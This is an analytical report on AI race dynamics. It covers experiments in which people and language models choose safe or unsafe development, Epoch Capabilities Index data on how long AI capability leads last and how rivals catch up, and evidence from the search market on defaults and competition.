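In the race models, developers choose their best response to a rival. Experiments can test whether people who fall behind or pull ahead behave that way. The most direct test so far is an online race that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han described in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

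### An online race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round and every later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

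A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback at the end of the race and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk for that race (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race faced no such risk, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

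For players who make the same choice in every round, the expected earnings in points are:

| Maximum risk | Safe, rival Safe | Unsafe, rival Safe | Safe, rival Unsafe | Unsafe, rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever its rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player earns more by making the same choice as its rival, and both earn far more if both choose Safe.

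Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before they collected data. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected participants' choices among gambles in a separate task to predict how often they chose Unsafe. But from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choices among gambles did not predict how often they chose it.

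The researchers then added the 10% version, in which Unsafe play rose to 64%. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in regressions that control for participants' backgrounds and allow for paired players' choices being linked. The groups also differed in ways other than risk level. The researchers ran the three versions at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.

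People responded to risk much less than theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They report that, at its main settings, the model predicts 98% Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. The model comes close to the human data only when its players choose much more randomly than at those settings.

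### Does falling behind make people less careful?

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Such a search can turn up patterns that arose by chance, so its results need to be confirmed with new participants.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to copy their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the regression coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice was 0.607, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so 65% of the time. The regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which lets some pairs be more inclined to Unsafe play than others, gives a weaker result. Its coefficient is 0.28, which multiplies the odds by 1.3, with a p-value of 0.057. (The p-value is the chance of finding an association at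 least this strong if none existed.)

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for being one step ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), so each step ahead reduces the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26%. If a player who is level would choose Unsafe half the time, one who is a step ahead would do so 43% of the time and one who is a step behind 57%. But this coefficient applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding the regression's interaction terms gives the association in the other cases:

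| Previous round | Coefficient per step ahead | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was therefore associated with more Unsafe play. The interaction responsible for this reversal (+0.466, p = 0.011) has stronger statistical support than the headline result. The paper tests the coefficients separately, not these sums, so the last two associations could still be zero. But the headline result applies only when both players had chosen Safe, which was true in a minority of rounds because players chose Safe only 42% of the time.

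The result also depends on what the regression includes. If the researchers leave out each player's first-round choice, the coefficient for being ahead shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). If they also leave out the interactions, the coefficient becomes positive (+0.106).

One reason for this instability is that a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival. In the same data, Pham and colleagues found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The leaders therefore included many people who habitually chose Unsafe, which could hide any tendency for a lead to make people more careful. Controlling for the first choice removes only part of this problem. Fernández Domingos and Han describe their coefficients as associations that do not isolate causes, although their title says falling behind "drives" unsafe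 development.

The rules also gave followers a reason to choose Unsafe that was unrelated to fear. A player who expected to lose could earn an extra 1.4 points per round by choosing Unsafe, with no risk unless they caught up.

A setback in this experiment took money only from the player who had chosen Unsafe, so the experiment measures people's willingness to gamble with their own earnings rather than their willingness to endanger others. People might be more careful if a setback hurt strangers, or less careful if somebody else bore the loss. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

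### Effort and gambling in other contests

Patent-race experiments measure how hard people compete but do not include a separate choice about safety. Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002) tested the 1987 model of the same name, in which the leader makes more effort than the follower. In the laboratory, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and changes in the gap mostly did not affect investment in the way the model predicts. Leaders also did not end up almost unopposed as the gap widened.

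Kassab and Xie got results closer to theory in a race where research effort always led to progress. Leaders made more effort than followers, though less than tied players. Players who started behind won less often. Kassab and Xie gave some players a head start, so their initial lead did not come from a habit of competing hard. This design gives better evidence about the effect of position than the online race does, but only about its effect on effort.

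Kassab and Xie also summarise two earlier experiments that bear on sudden leads. In an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018), stronger competition made firms that were level invest more and those that were behind invest less. Silipo (2005) let players choose between cooperating on research and working alone. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. Cooperation between two level developers could therefore become harder if one jumps ahead, or if a breakthrough brings the finish closer for both.

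Tournament experiments measure risk-taking instead of effort. Fernández Domingos and Han review these experiments, including work by Nieken and Sliwka (2010), and report that participants often take greater risks when they have little chance of winning or when the winner takes more of the reward. They also warn that the effect varies with the rules and with participants' past results. These findings are compatible with followers making less effort, because a developer that falls behind might spend less on research overall but put that money into a risky shortcut.

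### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models each play the two-player race against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Over the same rounds, human participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time. Opus 5 also responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

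In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was first or tied for first and 33% when it was last, as the "falling behind" account would suggest. But when the prompt gave the company's executive a strong taste for risk, leaders chose Unsafe more often (63%) than players in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues think this is probably because players that often choose Unsafe end up in front. The newer GPT-5.4-nano, without that instruction, chose Unsafe 84% to 87% of the time, depending on its position.

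These results are weak evidence about companies, because a sentence in the prompt can outweigh everything else. Changing the description of the executive's attitude to risk from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Models may also misunderstand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model that was not among the seven, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time.

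The study's new analysis of the human data is more useful. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict people's choices from five facts about the race. The rival's previous choice accounted for 48% of the model's predictive weight, and the gap between the players for only 14%. Even so, the predictions were barely better than guessing, so most of the variation between people remains unexplained. Pham and colleagues also recalculated the original coefficients and got almost identical values. This confirms the arithmetic but does not replicate the finding, because they used the same participants' data.

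### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three people who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In the standard version, two teams play governments (the United States and China) and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. The teams choose policies and divide their research effort among projects, some of which make AI safer. They can keep their moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

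When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. Company teams urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves. The companies closest to the finish either ignored safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

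In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind, usually a government allied with its companies, attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one important party secretly broke the agreement. Some teams showed restraint earlier in the game. Pausing before the most advanced stage often prevented a catastrophe, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues say such caution may be less realistic.

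The players never chose to delay, even though they were aware of the dangers. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk.

But the game's design probably made delay unattractive. Teams had victory conditions to meet, and several often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, on the final turn. A team that waited then had no later turn in which to deploy, whereas a real company can release its model a month later and still sell it.

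The records are also weak. Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the study is based on the impressions of three facilitators who had also helped design the game and judged the players' moves. The designers' 2019 paper, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, recommended role-play for exploring plausible futures, finding critical decisions and educating people. The games are better suited to those purposes than to measuring how often companies would cut corners.

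### How well participants stand in for companies

Experiments with students and online participants can show how people respond to simple incentives, and some of those responses may carry over to the people who run companies. Copying a rival's Unsafe choice is a plausible example, because a manager who sees a competitor release early faces a similar temptation. The overall rate of Unsafe play is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on a £2 prize, a 20-minute session and an anonymous opponent whom the player will never knowingly meet again. A company's decision to shorten testing involves many people and can lead to lawsuits, resignations or new regulation.

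The online race also rewarded winning more heavily than the AI market has so far. The winner's prize was 100 points, while nine rounds of development earned only about 5 to 22. An AI developer that comes second can still sell its model, so it has less reason to take risks to catch up.

Role-players often know more about AI than online participants, but they act out their own ideas of how a company behaves. Someone who believes that AI companies sacrifice safety to win will probably play one that does. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players with technical backgrounds concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business focused more on governance and markets. A game played by AI companies' own executives might therefore go differently.

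None of these studies tested a sudden lead in a race where players also choose how careful to be. In the online race, the gap could grow by at most half a step per round, and only through the players' own choices. A better test would move a randomly chosen player several steps forward mid-race and compare both players' later choices with those in races without a jump. It would also need setbacks that hurt other people.

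## Measurements of how large capability leads are and how long they last

The race models start with a capability gap whose size the modeler chooses. Test scores show roughly how large the gaps between real AI developers have been. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a continuous public record starting with GPT-4's release in March 2023.

### How the index measures a gap

Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

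expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 150 should score 50%, one at 155 should score 73%, and one at 160 should score 88%. Models at 175 and 180 should both score over 99%, so the benchmark is "saturated" for them, meaning that their scores are almost no help in telling which is better.

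Because many models take the same tests, Epoch AI can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together from the results. New results can therefore slightly change the scores of older models. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) also introduced a new version of the method, with better-justified ranges of uncertainty. For both reasons, small differences between scores published months apart may mean little.

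### How often the top place changes

In July 2026, Epoch AI calculated how long each model had held the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days. From Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, 17 models held the highest score, for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But many of those models replaced an older one from the same company. Epoch AI's scores and release dates show only eight changes of company:

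| Company in first place | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 201 by the end of June 2026 |

This count includes 16 leading models after GPT-4. The 17th may be Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day in February 2026 as OpenAI's slightly higher-scoring GPT-5.3 Codex. Including it would add two changes in the leading company, both on that day.

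OpenAI held first place for about 80% of the time after Claude 3 Opus appeared, including three unbroken periods of more than six months. The seven-week median understates how long companies lead because it counts a lead as over even when a company replaces its own best model. Leading companies therefore appear to have more time for testing than that median suggests. Four weeks of testing would use up more than half of a seven-week lead but only about 14% of a 200-day one.

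Some of these leads were too small to be meaningful. At the end of June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, although each score's uncertainty range was more than 11 points wide. Epoch AI notes that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

First place has changed companies at least once more since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had drawn level by October, and Mantell and Stewart reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now have the two highest scores, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

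A model with a narrow overall lead can still trail in one subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics version of the index but was three points behind Fable 5.1 on the software version. The two models tied on Artificial Analysis's own index.

### Turning points into months

A lead of a given number of months represents a larger capability gap when the field is moving faster. Epoch AI found that the highest score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year from then to December 2025. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Only 17 record-setting models went into the estimate, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain (1.3 to 3.1 times).

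An 8-point lead equaled almost a year of progress at the old pace and about six months at the new one. Progress may have sped up again in 2026. The record rose from 161.3 in April to 174 in November, or about 23 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take four months. But some of that rise could come from the change in method.

The estimated lag of open-weight models depends heavily on how the gap in points is converted into time. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best model overall on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found an average gap of 8 points. Dividing that gap by 15.5 points a year, the more exact rate, gives a lag of just over six months, but Epoch AI reports four months.

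Epoch AI doesn't divide. It looks back for the last date on which the best model in the world was no better than the current best open-weight model. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20 with a score of 151.6. The record had last been below that level in mid-November, just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The two methods then give different lags for Kimi K2.6:

| Date in 2026 | Points behind the best model | Lag by division | Lag by looking back |
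|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | 6.1 | 4.7 months | 5.0 months |
| April 23, after GPT-5.5 Pro | 7.8 | 6.0 months | 5.1 months |
| May 28 | 7.8 | 6.0 months | 6.3 months |

The lag calculated by division jumps whenever the leader releases a better model, while the lag measured by looking back grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The methods would always agree only if the record rose smoothly.

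Over the whole period, though, most of the difference between four and six months comes from Epoch AI's lenient test for "no better". Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model's main score has to be higher, the average lag is six months, about the same as by division. The six-month figure is more useful for judging how soon a follower could overtake, because a follower with a 5% chance of being level has probably not caught up.

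Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones.

### How large the jumps have been

Most new leaders have beaten the old record only slightly. Across the 16 identifiable steps from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median gain was 1.6 points, or about five weeks of progress at the recent pace. Only two steps were larger than 3.5 points. OpenAI made both in late 2024, with o1-mini (6.6 points) and o1 (6.2 points).

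GPT-4 was a large step but not far above the trend. It scored about 7 points more than the previous record holder, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. At the pace of that period, a year of progress was worth about 8 points. The scores of models from before 2023 are very uncertain, but GPT-4 seems to have led for so long mainly because its rivals were slow. Claude 2, which Anthropic released four months after GPT-4, still scored 6.5 points lower.

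OpenAI's o1 is a stronger candidate for a sudden jump. The record rose from 130.0 in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 142.7 in December with o1. At the earlier pace of 8.3 points a year, it would have risen by about 4 points in those six months. The remaining 8.6 points equal about a year of progress at that pace. Measured against the faster pace that Epoch AI later found, o1 was only four months ahead, partly because the faster trend includes o1 and the models that followed it. In hindsight, o1 looks more like the start of faster progress across the field than a one-time jump by one company.

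OpenAI's lead over other companies shrank quickly after it released o1. The best rival model at the time, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 7.6 points behind. DeepSeek's R1 cut the gap to 3.0 points 34 days after o1's release, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut it to 0.9 points after 69 days, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead after 98 days.

Claude Fable 5.2 may be another jump. It scored 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and Mantell and Stewart note that this is above the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models. But GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top, and trails it by only about three points on Artificial Analysis' separate index.

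Jumps can also happen in a single skill. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged that Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. There was no comparable lead in general capability. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released to the public in June, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro.

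Later figures suggest that Mythos may also have had a large effect on finding flaws. Mantell and Stewart report that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Some or all of the increase could have come from other models or from organisations looking harder. By November, an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from patches that had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding unknown flaws, so the test doesn't show that GLM 5.3 had caught up with Mythos.

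AI Impacts' survey of past technologies gives a rough base rate for large jumps. None of these AI jumps comes close to the survey's largest, such as the first nuclear weapons, which equaled a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. But AI was already improving fast, so a gain of the same size counts for fewer years. AI Impacts also searched for large jumps rather than choosing technologies at random, so its list cannot give the chance of one in any particular year. Leads worth several months are more common, since o1 and Mythos both had one within two years.

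### How rivals catch up

A follower can catch up by copying a method, training on the leader's outputs, hiring the leader's staff, or buying more computing power. These usually happen together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes, but some cases show the effect of one more clearly.

DeepSeek R1 is a good example of copying a method. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1, disclosed that the model had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and longer thinking. OpenAI did not publish the full recipe, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Rivals therefore knew what kind of method worked but had to work out how to implement it themselves.

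DeepSeek took about four months to pass o1-mini with R1, the first model from a company other than OpenAI to do so. In December 2024 it released V3, an ordinary language model that scored 133.0. It then used reinforcement learning to turn V3's base model into R1, which scored 139.7 in January 2025. This gain of 6.7 points was as large as o1-mini's had been, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only about 6% more computing power than V3. DeepSeek published its method and the model's weights, which made it easier for other developers to copy R1.

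*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) says that R1 surpassed o1. R1 narrowly beat o1 on some mathematics tests in DeepSeek's own comparison, but it was 3 points behind o1 on Epoch AI's index.

Training on another model's outputs is called distillation. DeepSeek openly used answers from its R1 model to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote that it had not done so intentionally, although web pages in its training data contained text from those models. Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so a developer can protect itself by keeping its best model internal.

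Hiring also spreads knowledge that companies don't publish. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was about 12 points behind the best model. That summer, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory. Its next flagship model, Muse Spark, was 3 points behind in April 2026. Meta was also spending heavily on data centres, so the new staff don't account for all of the improvement.

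The clearest case of catching up with computing power is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 with researchers from OpenAI and Google, among others. The table compares it with DeepSeek, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute in units of 10^24 arithmetic operations:

| Model | Date | Training compute | Points behind the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
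| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 | 11.6 |
| Grok 2 | December 2024 | 30 | 5.8 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 350 | 3.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 0.9 |

Grok 2's deficit doubled to 12 points when OpenAI released o1 five days later. xAI closed almost all of the gap within seven months. Grok 3 needed about 100 times as much computing power as DeepSeek's R1 to reach nearly the same score, which shows how much computing a good method can save. But DeepSeek could not keep up once its larger rivals also used reinforcement learning.

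DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, not money. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* links the United States' roughly tenfold advantage in computing power to a lead of about seven months over Chinese models. Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

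However, computing power doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier. Grok 4.20 was still close behind the leader in February 2026, but Grok 4.3 Beta was 9 points behind in April. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored almost 2 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out the same week, although both companies are Chinese and face the same export controls. Computing power seems to explain the lasting gap between American and Chinese developers better than it explains the order of companies within each country.

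A sudden lead based on a new method tends to last only months, because rivals can work the method out once they know it exists. A leader can keep its advantage for longer if it also has computing power that followers cannot buy. The lead is less likely to last if the nearest rivals have as much computing power, as Google did when it overtook OpenAI's o1.

### What public scores leave out

Public rankings date a model from its release, but the company may have had it for months before then. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, when it scored 147.1. In between, Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place with 144.9. If o3 was already that good when OpenAI announced it, OpenAI had the best known model from September 2024 to November 2025, a lead of about 14 months, which is longer than GPT-4's. The true lead could have been shorter, because the version OpenAI announced may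 have been weaker than the one it released, and Google may also have had unreleased models.

The same problem affects the 2026 record. If Mythos Preview was as capable in April as Fable 5 was in June, Anthropic held first place for up to three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, but the public record shows an unbroken lead for OpenAI.

Developers may also report only the results that make their models look good. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent rankings that publish every result. It requires at least four benchmarks per model. Saturation is harder to fix as models improve, because a leader that already gets nearly everything right can extend its lead with little change in its scores. Harder tests help, but the size of the lead remains uncertain until enough models have taken them.

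Even an accurately measured lead on the index may make little difference to users. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A customer who needs work of that standard would have to check the output of either leading model.

Epoch AI also calculates past leads from current estimates, which use benchmarks and results that did not exist at the time. Developers had less information when they decided how fast to move, so a company may have hurried to close a gap that was tiny according to later scores, or felt secure in a lead it had already lost.

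## Evidence from the search market: defaults, user data and court findings

Web search is a well-documented market for studying whether a better product takes an incumbent's customers. Google handles about 90% of the world's searches. Economists have run a controlled experiment on its users, and an American court has examined its contracts in detail. AI assistants now answer many of the same questions as search engines, so search is also an early test of how new AI products fare against an established firm.

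### How an incumbent keeps its users

Google's critics describe a feedback loop. Google pays browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine, which a device uses unless its owner changes the setting. Default placement brings in searches, which give Google more data about what people type and click. Google uses the data to improve its results, which attract more users and advertisers, and the advertising income pays for more default placements. Google replies that people choose it because it is better, that they can easily switch to a competitor, and that extra data does little to improve its results.

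Advertising income can help an incumbent keep a default even if its product is no better. Suppose a phone maker sells the default on phones whose owners make a billion searches a year. Owners make 40% of those searches on whichever engine is the default, and the rest on the incumbent's engine regardless. The incumbent earns 5 cents per search, while a rival with fewer advertisers earns 3 cents. The default is worth $20 million to the incumbent and $12 million to the rival, so the incumbent wins it for slightly more than $12 million, as in the pre-emption auction.

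The value of the default depends on how many people stick with it, and on whether they do so from preference or habit.

### An experiment with Google and Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, measured both. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample was 1,461 people, of whom 96% mainly used Google and the rest Microsoft's Bing. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups:

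| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | 1% |
| Active Choice | Asked people to choose a default and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 22% |
| Default Change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | About 40% |

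In the Active Choice group, where users had to choose a search engine and could do so easily, only 1.2% of Google users picked Bing. This shows that few people were using Google merely because they had never got round to switching.

Trying Bing had a much larger effect. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% switched. When the payments ended, a third of those who had switched chose to stay with Bing and the rest went back to Google. When the researchers later asked some of those who stayed why, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Many Google users had apparently underrated Bing.

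Inertia kept some people in the Default Change group on Bing. Among those who accepted the payment, Bing's share fell from 100% to 66% after a week and 46% after two months. Of those who were still using Bing and answered the exit survey, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found switching too much effort.

Offering people $1 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks raised Bing's share to 31%, so many users were close to indifferent between the two search engines. Offering $25 raised it only to 74%, so a sizeable minority strongly preferred Google.

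Allcott and colleagues also secretly worsened Bing for some of the people they paid to use it by reversing the order of results on each page. These people rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points. Google's internal experiments, which the court cited in 2024, similarly suggested that a significant fall in quality would cost Google little revenue.

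### Separating quality from inertia

Allcott and colleagues used a model to separate the reasons for Google's large share. On a browser that comes with Google, Bing's long-run share is:

Bing's share = (1 − φ) × S

Here φ is the share of people who never reconsider their default, and S is the share of the rest who think Bing is better by enough to justify the trouble of switching. The researchers estimated that φ is 34% and that the trouble of switching is negligible.

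The formula multiplies the two terms, so getting more people to pay attention adds little to Bing's share when few of them believe Bing is better. Suppose S, the share of attentive users who believe this, is 2%. Bing's share is then 0.66 × 2%, or 1.3%, and making everyone pay attention would raise it only to 2%. If experience instead raised S to 30%, Bing's share would be about 20%, even with a third of people still not paying attention.

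Allcott and colleagues then simulated several changes to the American desktop market, where their model gives Bing 11%:

- Removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs raises Bing's share to 24%.
- Showing Chrome users a choice screen when they first install the browser adds 1.3 points.
- Making Bing the default on every browser adds 39 points, but leaves consumers worse off by $73 each per year, because many would stay with an engine they like less.
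- Making Bing the default first and showing a choice screen later takes 15 points from Google and leaves consumers about as well off as before.

Google would therefore keep about three quarters of the market even without inertia and unfamiliarity, so most of its share reflects what people prefer after trying both search engines. These obstacles mainly affect the rival, cutting its share by more than half.

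The experiment gives less support to the idea that data protects Google. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies told Britain's competition authority in 2020 that they were in a "catch 22", because rivals needed search data to benefit much from measures to win users, but could get that data only from users. Using Bing's internal records, the researchers estimated that access to Google's data would raise the click rate on Bing's results from 23.5% to 24.8%. Each doubling of the data adds about the same small amount, so returns diminish. The researchers call this analysis more speculative than the rest, and it leaves out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more searches.

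The participants were paid survey-takers using desktop computers. They may respond more to a few dollars than other people do, and switching may be harder on phones. Microsoft supplied the Bing data, three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

A developer with a better AI model may face the same difficulty as Bing. People who never try the model cannot learn that it is better, and some who try it will hardly notice the difference.

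### Bing's chat launch as a test

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to Bing, before Google had one in its own search engine. This gave Bing a clear lead in one feature, but its share of worldwide search rose only from about 3.0% in January 2023 to about 3.4% at the end of the year, according to StatCounter, a web analytics firm. Google still had about 92%.

The experiment, run a year after the launch, may partly explain why so little changed. Participants compared the two companies' AI chat on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to +2 (Bing is a lot better). Google users who accepted $10 to try Bing gave an average score of −0.34 beforehand and about +0.3 two weeks later. At first, they thought Google was slightly ahead in the feature Microsoft had promoted, which was not necessarily a mistake because Google had its own chatbot by then. Even among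 Bing users, only 29% gave AI as a reason for using it, while 66% mentioned its reward points.

The test is limited because StatCounter counts visits that search engines send to websites, so it misses chats that answer a question without a click. Google also began releasing a competing chatbot within weeks, so Bing's lead was short. The result is good evidence that one new feature didn't displace Google, but weaker evidence about how a rival that is much better at everything would fare.

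ChatGPT did better as a separate product. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT's Search Marketing Share vs Google* (2024) reports an estimate by Rand Fishkin, who runs a market research company, of each service's share of search activity in October 2024. ChatGPT had 4.3%, Bing 2.0% and Google 83.5%. The estimate overstates ChatGPT's share by counting every prompt as a search and understates it by leaving out apps. Apparently, people who would not switch search engines to get a chatbot were willing to use one alongside their existing search engine.

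### United States v. Google

The US government and a group of states sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 the court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) summarises the reasoning. For more than a decade, Google had paid billions of dollars for agreements that made it the default at the most efficient points of access to search. These agreements kept rivals from gathering the searches and data they needed to compete, and discouraged others from investing in search. They also let Google earn monopoly profits from advertising without fear of losing its position.

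The court and Allcott and colleagues, who ran the experiment, both concluded that defaults matter. The court emphasised the data that rivals lost, but Allcott and colleagues found that data matters little for Bing's quality and that Google's default position works mainly by keeping people from learning what Bing is like.

Generative AI hardly featured in the first phase of the case. The 286-page ruling in 2024 mentioned ChatGPT only twice, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. At the 2025 hearings on remedies, the first witness described AI as a competitive threat, and the court had to decide both how to revive competition in search and how to stop Google from extending its dominance to AI.

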